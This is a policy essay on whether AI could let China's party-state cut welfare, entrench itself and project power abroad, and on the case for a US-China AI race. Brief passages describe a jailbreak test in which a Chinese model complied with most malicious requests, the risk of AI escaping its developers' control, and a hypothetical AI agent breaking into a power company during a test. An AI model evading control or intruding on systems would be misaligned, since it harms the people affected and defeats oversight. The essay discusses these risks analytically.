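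### Why rulers share income

The argument applies to any government, and it assumes that rulers mainly want to stay in power. In the theory of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the poor majority in a dictatorship may gain from a revolution if the rich keep too much, so rulers pay them enough to make revolt not worthwhile. But people can usually organise only occasionally, for instance during a slump. Once the threat of revolt passes, rulers have less reason to keep paying, and everyone knows this. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why some elites granted the vote, since voters can defend a benefit even after the threat has passed.

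Xi has complained that benefits are hard to lower once raised. This is a drawback for the finance ministry, but it is also why a pension is worth more to a farmer than a one-off payment.

Rulers also need people's work. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that governments build schools and roads largely because educated people produce more and pay more tax. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes a similar argument and adds that investing in people can change the regime. Authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education, and both places became democracies about two generations later.

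Finally, a government needs people to enforce its rules, and Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this limits it. It can't badly mistreat the groups from which it recruits its soldiers and police, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI developer Anthropic, also writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the need for humans to carry out orders limits how repressive today's autocracies can be. Mike Magee quotes the passage on The Health Care Blog.

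### How AI could weaken each reason

Drago and Laine compare advanced AI to oil. Political scientists call a country that lives off oil or minerals a rentier state, and its rulers can get rich without a healthy or educated population. If AI did most of the work, governments would get their money from the few companies that owned it and would gain little by investing in anyone else. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse.

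The record of oil states is mixed, as two cases from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog show. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor.

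Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt. Oman's rulers didn't need their people's taxes, but they had reason to fear a revolt. The fear of revolt may therefore matter more than the need for taxpayers, and AI would do the most damage if it removed both. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove both. They think a state with advanced AI could spot nearly every threat, that cheap drones could defeat an armed uprising, and that a government that had bought people off could later go back to repressing them.

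The Chinese state is in some ways well placed to fund itself from automated production. Firms already pay over 90 percent of its taxes, and it owns many large companies outright, so it could collect AI profits without taxing households. But much of what firms pay comes indirectly from what people earn and spend, so for now mass job losses would cost the government more than they saved it.

The argument about enforcers predates today's AI. *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression*, a 2016 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, pointed out that a leader who could automate repression would no longer have to pay off police and militias. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei warns that an army of automated drones could obey unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to object to. He has a commercial interest, because Anthropic competes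 with Chinese developers and the essay calls for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but that doesn't affect the argument's logic. The argument is weaker on timing, because Wuxi's helmet-checking robots are a long way from replacing riot police.

### A simple model

A small model shows how surveillance and job losses pull in opposite directions. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration.

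Suppose that a group would gain *g* yuan per person from a successful revolt, and that *s* is the chance that the police catch the organisers first. If the group tries to revolt, it gains *g* with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise gets nothing, so its average gain is (1 − *s*) × *g*. It stays quiet if the government pays it at least that much:

transfer needed = (1 − *s*) × *g*

| Chance that police catch the organisers first | Transfer needed if revolt would gain 1,000 yuan | Transfer needed if revolt would gain 2,000 yuan |
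|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 0.4 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 200 |

If *g* is 1,000 yuan, raising *s* from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the necessary payment from 800 yuan to 200. If job losses then double *g*, because people without wages have more to gain from changing the system, the payment rises to 400 yuan, which is still half of what the government paid before surveillance improved.

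But a jump from 0.2 to 0.8 is very large. The best estimate for Chinese cities is that a large increase in police AI prevents about a quarter of the extra unrest that good protest weather would otherwise bring. This doesn't measure *s*, but if surveillance cut the chance of a successful revolt by the same proportion, from 0.8 to 0.6, the payment would fall only to 600 yuan. Doubling *g* would then raise it to 1,200, well above the original 800. In this model, AI makes rulers less generous only if it improves surveillance faster than it gives people reasons to revolt.

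Job losses also make surveillance a better investment. Each increase of 0.1 in *s* saves 100 yuan per person when *g* is 1,000 and 200 yuan when *g* is 2,000. A government facing mass displacement would therefore have more reason to spend on both payments to people and surveillance.

The model omits a great deal. It assumes that organisers whom the police catch gain nothing, but they could also be imprisoned, and the fear of prison would lower the payment further. It also leaves out the cost of surveillance and rulers' other reasons for sharing income. It treats the group as one person, although people usually decide whether to join a protest by watching what others do.

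It also assumes that surveillance does not change *g*. In 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned the Covid health codes of some bank depositors red, which stopped them from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the case in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* and argue that such abuses and false alarms create new grievances, which could raise *g*. Propaganda could lower *g* if it convinced people that they had little to gain from change. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei lists personalised propaganda, kept up over years, among the tools that AI could give autocrats.

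People also act on what they believe *s* to be, which may be far from its true value. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. The bluff saves the state a lot of money while it lasts, but it can collapse suddenly if people see the system fail, and the government would then have to pay much more at short notice.

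### Did surveillance replace welfare in Chinese counties?

Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) comes closest to testing this theory. Xu starts from the fact that people in a dictatorship hide what they think, so rulers can't tell committed opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied. Rulers therefore pay for things that everyone can use, such as clinics. This doesn't win over the committed opponents, but it satisfies enough moderates that few people will join them. If surveillance reveals who the committed opponents are, arresting them is cheaper than paying for clinics.

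Xu uses the fact that the Golden Shield Project, the police's digital system, reached different places at different times. He compares changes in counties that had completed a stage of the project with changes in counties that hadn't. This removes the effect of fixed differences between counties, such as one having always been richer.

The first stage built population databases, ID checks in hotels and stations, and internet monitoring tools. About 40 prefectures seem to have finished it by 2005, which Xu infers from awards that the Ministry of Public Security gave them. To study this stage, he uses the budgets of about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. The second stage put camera systems into 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. To study it, he uses 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017, taken from a database kept by a US congressional commission.

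| Outcome | Estimated effect of surveillance |
|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | 3.6 to 11.6 percent higher |
| Political detentions per county per year | 0.08 to 0.10 more (average 0.13) |
| Welfare spending per county | About 31 million yuan lower than otherwise |
| Agriculture spending per county | About 10 million yuan lower than otherwise |
| Education spending | No clear effect |
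| Hospital beds | 2.4 percent fewer than otherwise |
| Grain output | 4.7 percent lower than otherwise |
| Welfare centres and numbers of pupils | No clear effect |

The ranges come from two methods that should err in opposite directions, so the true values probably lie between their estimates. Xu describes the effect on detentions as almost a doubling, which is around 60 more recorded detentions a year across all 660 pilot areas, though the database certainly misses many. The result holds when Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest, are excluded. Before the cameras arrived, detentions followed almost the same trend in the last group of pilot counties as in counties that never joined.

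The evidence on repression is fairly strong, but the evidence on welfare is weaker. Welfare spending still grew in the counties with surveillance, but more slowly than elsewhere, and the data cover only two years after the first stage was complete. In the second of those years, 2007, Beijing extended the minimum living allowance to the whole countryside. If the prefectures that were slow to finish their police systems were also poorer, the extension would have raised welfare spending most in the places that Xu uses for comparison.

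Money could also have moved from welfare to the police. Xu answers that a tight budget can't fully explain the shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture spending, because it was about 60 percent larger than the rise in security spending. By the same figures, though, a tight budget could account for nearly two-thirds of the shortfall. These estimates are in yuan rather than percentages, which gives the biggest spenders more weight.

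The second stage provides little evidence on this point, because most of the clear effects are on crops. Xu argues that city cameras could hardly have made rural services more efficient, so efficiency can't explain why farm output grew more slowly. But farm output is an odd measure of what a government provides. It also tends to grow more slowly where farmland is turning into suburbs, and Xu's controls for land area and industry may not fully capture that.

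The study also predates most of today's AI. It shows how databases and cameras affected county budgets, but the central government makes the largest decisions about pensions. Nationally, surveillance and social spending have both grown a great deal since 2005, so one hasn't simply replaced the other. This doesn't contradict Xu, because social spending might have grown faster without the surveillance.

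It is also unclear how long the effects last. By 2017 the pilot counties were detaining no more people than the others. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. According to Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), his later research found that digital surveillance deters people from taking part in politics, and that it can expand quickly because people barely notice it. Chen and Zhan's *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* also finds that it makes Chinese citizens more compliant, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched. In the model above, *s* might therefore rise sharply when cameras are installed, then gradually fall back.

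### Why officials still answer letters

For *Street-level responsiveness of city governments in China, Germany, and the United States* (2023), Köhler, Matsusaka and Wu asked mayors' offices in more than 6,000 cities how to start a business. Chinese and German cities answered 36 to 37 percent of the requests and American cities 22 percent, according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, an economics blog. Scanlon cites these figures as a sign that fear of protest makes Chinese officials responsive. They are weak evidence of that, because a mayor who wants economic growth has reason to help someone open a business even without fearing protest.

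Chen, Pan and Yiqing Xu (2016) tested the motive directly by sending online requests to 2,103 county governments and varying the wording at random. About a third of the counties responded to the basic version. They were considerably more responsive when the writer threatened collective action or threatened to complain to higher levels of government. A working version of the study, *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, adds that the threat of collective action made officials more likely to reply in public, while presenting the writer as a loyal, long-standing Party member made no difference.

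Distelhorst and Hou sent more than 1,200 appeals to Chinese "Mayor's Mailboxes" for *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule* and found the service comparable to similar services in democracies. It was better in more modern places and in places with more social conflict. Their separate experiment, *Ingroup Bias in Official Behavior*, found that officials were 33 percent less likely to help people with ethnic Muslim names.

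As is often argued, these experiments show that the Party currently depends on its citizens. But if officials answer because they fear collective action, they may stop answering once surveillance makes collective action unlikely. The threat of a complaint to superiors should last longer, because it depends on Beijing wanting to discipline local officials, and AI could make complaints easier to sort and harder to hide. A villager might then get a quicker answer about a blocked drain but still have no way to demand a bigger pension. Similarly, research described in Noema's *China's 'responsive' authoritarianism* found that local officials' microblogs may improve services but leave their balance of power with citizens largely unchanged.

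### Other reasons to keep sharing

Even if machines replaced workers, China's leaders would have a reason to give people money, because someone would have to buy what the machines made. This is a good reason to expect help during a slump, when consumption is weak and prices are falling, as they are now, but it doesn't guarantee a decent income for people whom the economy no longer employs. Drago and Laine argue that an economy can produce whatever its most powerful members want, such as weapons or space stations, without ordinary consumers. China's economy already relies heavily on investment and exports, so it could probably go further in that direction than most. Foreign demand limits how much China can export, but nothing comparable limits what its government can order for itself.

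Ageing makes workers scarcer, which should strengthen their position for some years, although AI could replace many of the missing workers. Ageing also offers a rough test of the pessimists' argument, because retired people do little paid work and a government that cared only about productive citizens would neglect them. The party-state does pay them pensions, but the gap between the pensions of retired employees and retired farmers suggests that it gives very modest support to people with little political influence. It might treat displaced workers without connections similarly.

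The Party's ideology gives it a further reason to share wealth, but does not oblige it to. Zeng imagines machines one day producing enough for everyone, which would let the Party present free distribution as the communist society Marx described. An oil monarchy has no such doctrine to live up to. Still, the Party decides what its doctrine requires, and under Xi it has promoted "common prosperity" while warning about welfare. The doctrine would make generosity easier to justify if the leadership wanted it.

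The Party currently depends on its citizens most for staff. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, a recent book chapter by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes a system that merges digital technology with grassroots organisations. In Iran, when technology failed to keep people at home, the regime needed men who were willing to shoot them. Protests spread to all 31 provinces in January 2026 despite AI-driven street cameras. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have passed 30,000.

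*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six government AI systems, including the one in Xinjiang, and notes that AI sharply reduces the cost and labour of surveillance. Chinese police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later. But so far AI mainly replaces the people who watch screens and match records. The officers who make arrests and face crowds are much harder to replace, and their refusal to follow orders would matter most.

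### How entrenchment could follow

Entrenchment means that a regime has become very hard to remove or reform. On the pessimists' account, nobody has to plan it. It could come about through a series of steps that each look sensible at the time:

1. Companies hand more work to AI, and the state gets more of its money from those companies and less from workers.
2. Displaced people come to rely on payments from the state.
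3. Surveillance identifies organisers before they have a following.
4. Automated forces take over tasks that human officers might refuse.

In their summary of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine fear that this sequence could end in "permanent and frozen" power structures. Amodei writes of "potentially permanent" repression.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government gains economic power over its citizens when it funds them instead of relying on their taxes. Redistribution, if used as a remedy, could therefore make citizens more dependent on the state. A bookkeeper with a private employer can lose her job for protesting, but the police have to pressure her employer first. If she lived on a monthly state allowance, an official could stop it directly. How the payments work may matter as much as their size. An automatic pension for every old person gives officials less leverage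 than an allowance they can review each year.

Sania and colleagues find that even fragmented AI systems can become entrenched, because responsibility is spread so widely that nobody has to answer for them. China's overlapping police platforms may be very difficult for a future reformer to dismantle, even if they are less capable than one national system.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out opposition. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards disaster without serious resistance. He expects people to fight over AI before it arrives, because they will act on what they think is coming. The Wuhan robotaxi dispute supports this expectation, since the authorities stepped in long before robotaxis had replaced most drivers. His objection is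 weaker for the later steps, because surveillance and automated policing would suppress that kind of resistance. If he is right, Chinese workers' influence over what they get is greatest in the years before AI can do most jobs.

Of the four steps, China has taken only the surveillance of organisers very far. Carvalho (2025), an Oxford economist who worries about AI breaking egalitarian institutions around the world, treats the danger as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very serious outcome. Full entrenchment in China seems to be a tail risk too. A milder outcome, in which the Party is only harder to pressure than before, is much more likely.

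### Threats from inside the regime

Protests directly removed 10 of the 44 authoritarian regimes that lost power between 2000 and 2017, according to a count quoted in Kling's *1984 finally has arrived*. Elections removed another 19, often after mass protests, and the remaining 15 ended in other ways. China holds no national elections that the Party could lose. If surveillance also made mass protest hopeless, the main remaining danger to the Party would come from people inside the regime.

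Xu expects digital surveillance to reduce the danger of a coup as well, because a ruler who can stop protests early relies less on soldiers. A leader could also use the same tools to track his colleagues' phones and travel as easily as anyone else's. But a leader who replaced thousands of officers with one platform would depend on the few people who controlled it, and any of them could be more dangerous than a disloyal police chief is now. Keeping several rival security agencies, as Pei thinks the Party deliberately does, guards against this but also keeps the data scattered. The leadership therefore has to choose between seeing more of the public and being safer from its own security chiefs.

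*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. In its account, AI agents would not be loyal in any human sense, because they have no feelings to appeal to and no fear of punishment, and rulers would also face more redundant and angry citizens. Growing anger is plausible wherever the state doesn't compensate people who become redundant. The claim about loyalty assumes that developers will never learn to make AI reliably obedient, which is an open question. Obedient AI would create a different problem if the Party split, because it would serve whichever faction controlled it.

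Such a split is most likely during a succession. China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, so a handover has no fixed date and rivals can't simply wait for one. AI might help Xi notice colleagues who are building a following and remove them early. But the more of them he removed, the fewer people would have enough support to succeed him without a fight.

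## What would a Chinese lead in AI mean for other countries?

A Chinese lead in AI would probably be most dangerous for Taiwan, China's neighbours and the Party's critics abroad. It is much less clear that China could use a lead to dominate the world, or that racing against China would make anyone safer. Chinese companies already sell surveillance and censorship equipment to other governments, which doesn't require the world's best AI. China and the United States resumed formal talks on AI in September 2026, but have agreed on very few limits on either country.

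The usual argument for racing China has four steps:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain lasting power over the others.
2. The values of its government will shape the result.
3. Chinese dominance would be much worse than the likely alternative.
4. Racing is the best way to prevent it.

Someone who is 70 percent sure of each step, given the ones before it, should be only 24 percent sure of all four.

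### Would a lead bring lasting power?

*The Free World Must Prevail*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, makes the boldest case that a lead in AI could bring military dominance. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to act as billions of automated scientists and complete decades of military research in a few years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and could even let the leading country find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons.

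In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares a country without advanced AI fighting one that has it to mice fighting humans. He worries that a lead in AI could grow by itself, because each generation of AI helps build the next. He accepts that nuclear weapons might still deter an attack, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on them.

Both arguments depend on AI speeding up production as well as research. A better drone design is of little military use until someone has built the drones in large numbers, and China is the world's largest manufacturer. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build new factories quickly, but rivals would have time to react during construction. A country with slightly worse models and many more factories might also end up stronger than one with better models.

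In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks what the winner would do with a year's head start. It could sabotage or bomb its rival's AI projects, share the technology, or just enjoy faster growth until the rival caught up. America had the atomic bomb to itself for four years. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to use it on Moscow before the Soviet Union had one, but that was never going to happen, so the monopoly ended.

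Gwern writes about an American lead, but the question applies equally to a Chinese one. A lead gives a country lasting power only if the lead keeps growing or the country is willing to attack while it can. American models are already several months ahead of Chinese ones, but this has given the United States no obvious power over China. That may change with much stronger AI.

*2028* (2026), a policy paper from Amodei's company, Anthropic, is more moderate. It warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and describes a continuing contest over the best models, their use at home, their spread abroad and political stability. This seems a better description of the next few years than a repeat of the Gulf War. A continuing contest is also a weaker reason to take large risks to be first.

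### Whose values would the leader spread?

Anthropic argues that the political systems in which companies build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for everyone. There is already some evidence for this, since someone in Nairobi who downloads a Chinese model and doesn't retrain it also gets any censorship its developer trained into it.

But obedient AI would follow a government's orders even when they conflicted with the country's values. Amodei ranks democracies that are strong in AI second on his list of worries, after the Chinese Communist Party, and also includes AI companies such as his own. AI tools need so few operators that a handful of people could use them against their own country without relying on soldiers and officials who might refuse. An American lead could therefore give one president or chief executive a great deal of power.

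In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the strategy of having democracies win the AI race is fundamentally flawed and against America's security interests. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people. If the winner loses control of its AI, it matters little which government it answered to.

Supporters of an American lead reply that Chinese developers are less careful. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These are serious weaknesses, but the test measures how easily a criminal could misuse a model, and it is much weaker evidence about whether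 a future Chinese system would escape its developers' control.

### How bad would Chinese dominance be?

People who fear a Chinese victory in AI may have at least three dangers in mind: China might conquer or coerce other countries, other countries might copy its system or come to depend on its technology, or the Party might use AI to make itself impossible to remove at home. China's record of surveillance is good evidence for the danger at home but much weaker evidence for the danger of conquest. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* makes this argument against Amodei, who concedes that Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from the Party's AI.

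China's foreign policy has been fairly restrained for a great power. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. It acknowledges only one overseas military base, in Djibouti, and promises never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States has bases in dozens of countries and has fought several wars far from home since 1979.

However, China was weak at sea for most of that time, so its restraint is limited evidence of how it would behave if it were strong. The United States also kept mostly to its own continent until the 1890s, when it became rich enough to build a large navy and then took Spain's colonies. China has fought India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam along its borders, and refuses to rule out force against Taiwan. The danger therefore differs greatly between countries. Taiwan could lose its self-government, and India or the Philippines could lose disputed territory.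 Brazil would be more likely to face pressure over trade and technology.

Aschenbrenner gives a reason to fear Chinese dominance that doesn't depend on Americans having better values. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a system that can find and correct its mistakes. A dictator with robot police and near-perfect lie detection could make his mistakes permanent. This argument should appeal even to people who dislike American foreign policy.

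Some utilitarians, who judge outcomes by how well people's lives go, make a version of this case that concedes more to the Party. If AI made everyone rich and revolt impossible, they argue, most people might live comfortably, and the Party might tolerate more criticism because it had less to fear. But society could still miss most of what the future might have offered, because moral progress often starts with unpopular campaigns, and the Party breaks up campaigns it doesn't control. If that loss lasted for many generations, it could outweigh the comfort.

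The hope that the Party would relax its controls once it felt secure is doubtful. Authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed for that reason alone, and under Xi the Party has tightened its controls even though no organised opposition threatens it. The pessimistic part of this picture is also uncertain, because nobody can predict what a free society would discover or whether the United States would remain free.

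For most of the world, the alternative to Chinese dominance is American dominance, and people in Nigeria, for example, can't vote in either country. American courts, elections and newspapers still give them some protection, because they can expose harmful policies and sometimes reverse them. That protection is weaker for Nigerians than for Americans, and it would weaken further if AI let presidents avoid those checks.

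### Would the Party share the gains?

Some critics of the AI race argue that the Chinese Communist Party, being committed to common prosperity, would share AI's wealth more widely than the United States, where owners of technology companies might keep most of it. They think a fairer distribution could make up for a loss of free speech.

China's fiscal record is evidence against this. Its taxes and cash benefits lower inequality by only about 3.5 Gini points, compared with more than 10 in the United States, which itself redistributes less than most OECD countries. Including schools and health care raises China's figure, but not above those of other middle-income countries.

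China is still fairly poor, and AI would change what it can afford. The state's control of banks and large companies would also make it easier to share the new wealth. But Xi's warnings about welfare and the government's spending choices so far suggest that this wealth would go first to industry and national strength.

Foreigners would have even less claim on the money, as no government shares much of its income with people abroad. Poorer countries currently get cheap access to Chinese AI because they can download good models for free, which American companies offer less of. Chinese companies release these models to compete for users, so this access could end if they decided to keep their best models private.

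None of this shows that the United States would share AI's gains well, but American voters could at least demand a share by voting for a party that promised one, which Chinese farmers cannot do.

### Does racing help?

Racing could prevent Chinese dominance and still be a mistake if it made people more likely to lose control of AI. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how bad each outcome would be:

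fall in the chance of Chinese dominance × harm of dominance > rise in the chance of losing control × harm of losing control

Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing cuts the chance of Chinese dominance from 10 percent to 5 percent but raises the chance of losing control of AI from 10 percent to 13 percent. Racing is then worthwhile only if Chinese dominance would be more than 60 percent as bad as losing control. If racing raised the risk of losing control by only 1 percentage point, the threshold would be 20 percent. Someone who expects Chinese dominance to mean a comfortable dictatorship and loss of control to mean human extinction should accept very little extra risk of losing control, while someone who thinks permanent dictatorship would be almost as bad as extinction can accept more.

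Aschenbrenner would disagree that racing makes it harder to keep control. He thinks a two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months at a critical point to make its AI safe, whereas a two-month lead would leave no time for this. He doubts that a treaty could replace a lead, because either side could gain too much by breaking it. Anthropic thinks that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that China would then be more willing to cooperate on safety.

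A US lead over China would be shared by several competing companies. If OpenAI stopped for six months, Anthropic and Google could overtake it, however far behind Chinese companies were. The US government could make them all stop at once, but officials who believe they are in a race have less reason to do that. Anthropic warns that close competition could make governments reluctant to regulate. A bigger lead would ease this pressure only if American leaders thought it was big enough, and politicians who have promised to win may never think so.

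Gwern adds that an American push to beat China to advanced AI can provoke China into racing when it otherwise would not. If the United States reached human-level AI first and showed it off, Xi might declare a national emergency and order an effort to catch up. This is plausible, since Beijing has so far put adoption and self-sufficiency ahead of developing frontier AI quickly.

Slowing China down and speeding America up are separate policies, though people often treat them as one. Amodei says that refusing to sell China chips and chip-making tools may be the most important action available, and this doesn't require American companies to go any faster. Someone could support chip controls and still want American developers to slow down. Chip controls have drawbacks, since they have pushed China to build its own chip industry, but the case for them is stronger than the case for racing in general.

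### The surveillance trade

Other countries can already see some effects of Chinese AI, before any superintelligence exists. Chinese companies sell cameras, face recognition, phone-hacking tools and internet filters around the world. Weber's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, a report for America's National Endowment for Democracy, answers two arguments that these sales matter little.

Analysts disagree about whether cost will keep other governments from copying China's system. In 2019 Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole thought that most governments couldn't afford it and would copy Russia's cheaper mix of restrictive laws and intimidation. Weber replies that even very poor countries such as Zimbabwe and Uganda have found the money. Chinese suppliers offer free trials and low prices, and Chinese state lenders finance some purchases. Ecuador paid for its equipment partly with oil.

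The other reason is that Chinese surveillance depends on large numbers of police and informers, whom China can't export. But Weber points out that China had only about one uniformed police officer for every 700 people a decade ago, while Iran's Basij militia alone had roughly one member for every 89 people in 2022. Many autocracies therefore have the staff and lack only the technology. Suppliers also provide training. Meiya Pico, a Chinese digital forensics company, has trained police in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. According to Weber, Huawei engineers helped Zambian officials get into opposition politicians' phones, though Huawei has denied this.

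Comparing Iran's militia with China's uniformed police is a bit unfair, because it leaves out China's grid workers and informers. But Weber is right about the broader point that a government doesn't need to copy the whole Chinese system to stop a march in its capital.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, finds that China is unusually strong in exporting facial recognition, compared with its other advanced technologies. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to buy it from China, especially in years of unrest. They aren't more likely to buy AI from the United States or other advanced technologies from China, so the pattern isn't just a result of poor or autocratic countries trading more with China.

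The study also found that these imports coincide with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. That doesn't prove the cameras caused the decline. A president who plans to jail his opponents may buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year, and he might have been able to jail them without the cameras.

Internet filters can be even more useful to such a president. In September 2025 journalists and researchers published findings from more than 100,000 documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company with ties to Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's internet firewall. Geedge had supplied filtering systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, where the buyer was a military government fighting a civil war. The equipment sits inside internet providers' networks, where it can inspect traffic, block websites and the tools people use to get around blocks, and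 trace activity to individual customers.

In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that it traced to China. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) reports that the users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that would search social media for human rights protests, and to write sales pitches for it. According to the promotional text, the results would go to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests abroad. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning another user, who wanted help with a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records to track Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people.

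The episode shows that people in China's surveillance business were using an American model, even though OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China. An American lead in AI therefore doesn't necessarily keep the technology away from them. The sales pitch isn't evidence that the tool worked or that any embassy used it.

### Do sellers push these systems, or do buyers seek them?

Sales to foreign governments rise when their own citizens protest, which suggests that demand from buyers matters a lot. If Chinese salespeople were the main cause, there would be no obvious reason for this timing. Chinese police also bought more facial recognition after unrest, so foreign governments seem to be reacting much as Chinese cities did.

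Subsidies and free trials show that sellers also promote the equipment, and Beijing has political reasons to help them. Weber argues that the exports strengthen friendly autocrats and could give Beijing access to data that Chinese companies collect abroad, because Chinese law obliges them to cooperate with the intelligence services. Governments that have sent Chinese dissidents back to China, such as Thailand's, could use the equipment to find others. But Weber doesn't show that Beijing plans most of the sales, and companies with unsold cameras would offer discounts anyway.

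A supplier's nationality can matter little. Pakistan's government used filtering equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company, before it turned to the Chinese company Geedge, which reused some of Sandvine's hardware. Amnesty International found that the newer system also contained products from the American company Niagara Networks and the French company Thales. If only Chinese equipment had been banned, Pakistan could still have bought from other sellers, though perhaps at higher prices and with less help running the system.

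Much of this trade would continue whoever led in AI. Cameras and filters are already good enough, and police don't need the most advanced models to identify protesters. Better AI could still make the systems cheaper to run, because software could read the intercepted messages that officers don't have time to read. Western governments could act on their own suppliers now, before it is clear who will lead.

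### What the race does to China

Competition with the United States makes it harder for Beijing to slow AI down. An official who wants to delay robots in a factory has to explain why China should give up ground to the United States, and opponents of a robot tax already make this argument. So far the pressure hasn't stopped Beijing from urging caution. In October 2026, when American chip controls were already strict, the State Council told officials to be cautious about AI in labour-intensive industries. If Beijing came to see AI as a question of survival, local leaders would find it harder to protect jobs.

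The race could also strengthen the case for compensating displaced workers. Anthropic lists political stability during the economic transition as one of the four fronts of the competition, and a country where displaced workers block the streets would be in a weaker position. But a government can get stability from pensions or policing, and race pressure favours whichever is quicker, which in China is usually policing.

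Foreign rivalry also helps security officials justify tighter control. The Ministry of State Security, for instance, has blamed foreign forces even for young people "lying flat". A security agency that can link ordinary discontent to an enemy abroad can ask for more money and data.

Such officials can find support in American arguments for racing. Amodei wants democracies to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raises the possibility that people can no longer accept autocracy once AI is powerful enough. A Chinese leader who reads this could reasonably conclude that an American lead threatens the Party's survival, and that China should race harder and watch its citizens more closely. The Party would probably want more surveillance anyway. But even if some people see an American lead as purely defensive, Beijing probably won't.

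### What Beijing and Washington have agreed

The American and Chinese governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new round on AI safety. Some former American officials support the talks because they think Washington would learn about China's progress and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

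The first session of the new round of US-China talks on AI took place in September as part of regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the proposal left out chip export controls. Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, but they are the part of AI policy that Beijing most wants to change.

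Donald Trump and Xi accepted the idea at the White House later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical announcements. Both governments promised regular exchanges on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The American text calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, while the Chinese text uses "AI".

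Even rivals could benefit from a channel for warning each other. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a badly designed test. Beijing might mistake this for an attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the channel works only if officials know what has happened and are willing to admit it. Chinese local officials often hide bad news from Beijing, and American companies may hesitate to tell their government about an embarrassing failure.

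Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, which is a clear example of the AI race getting in the way of safety rules.

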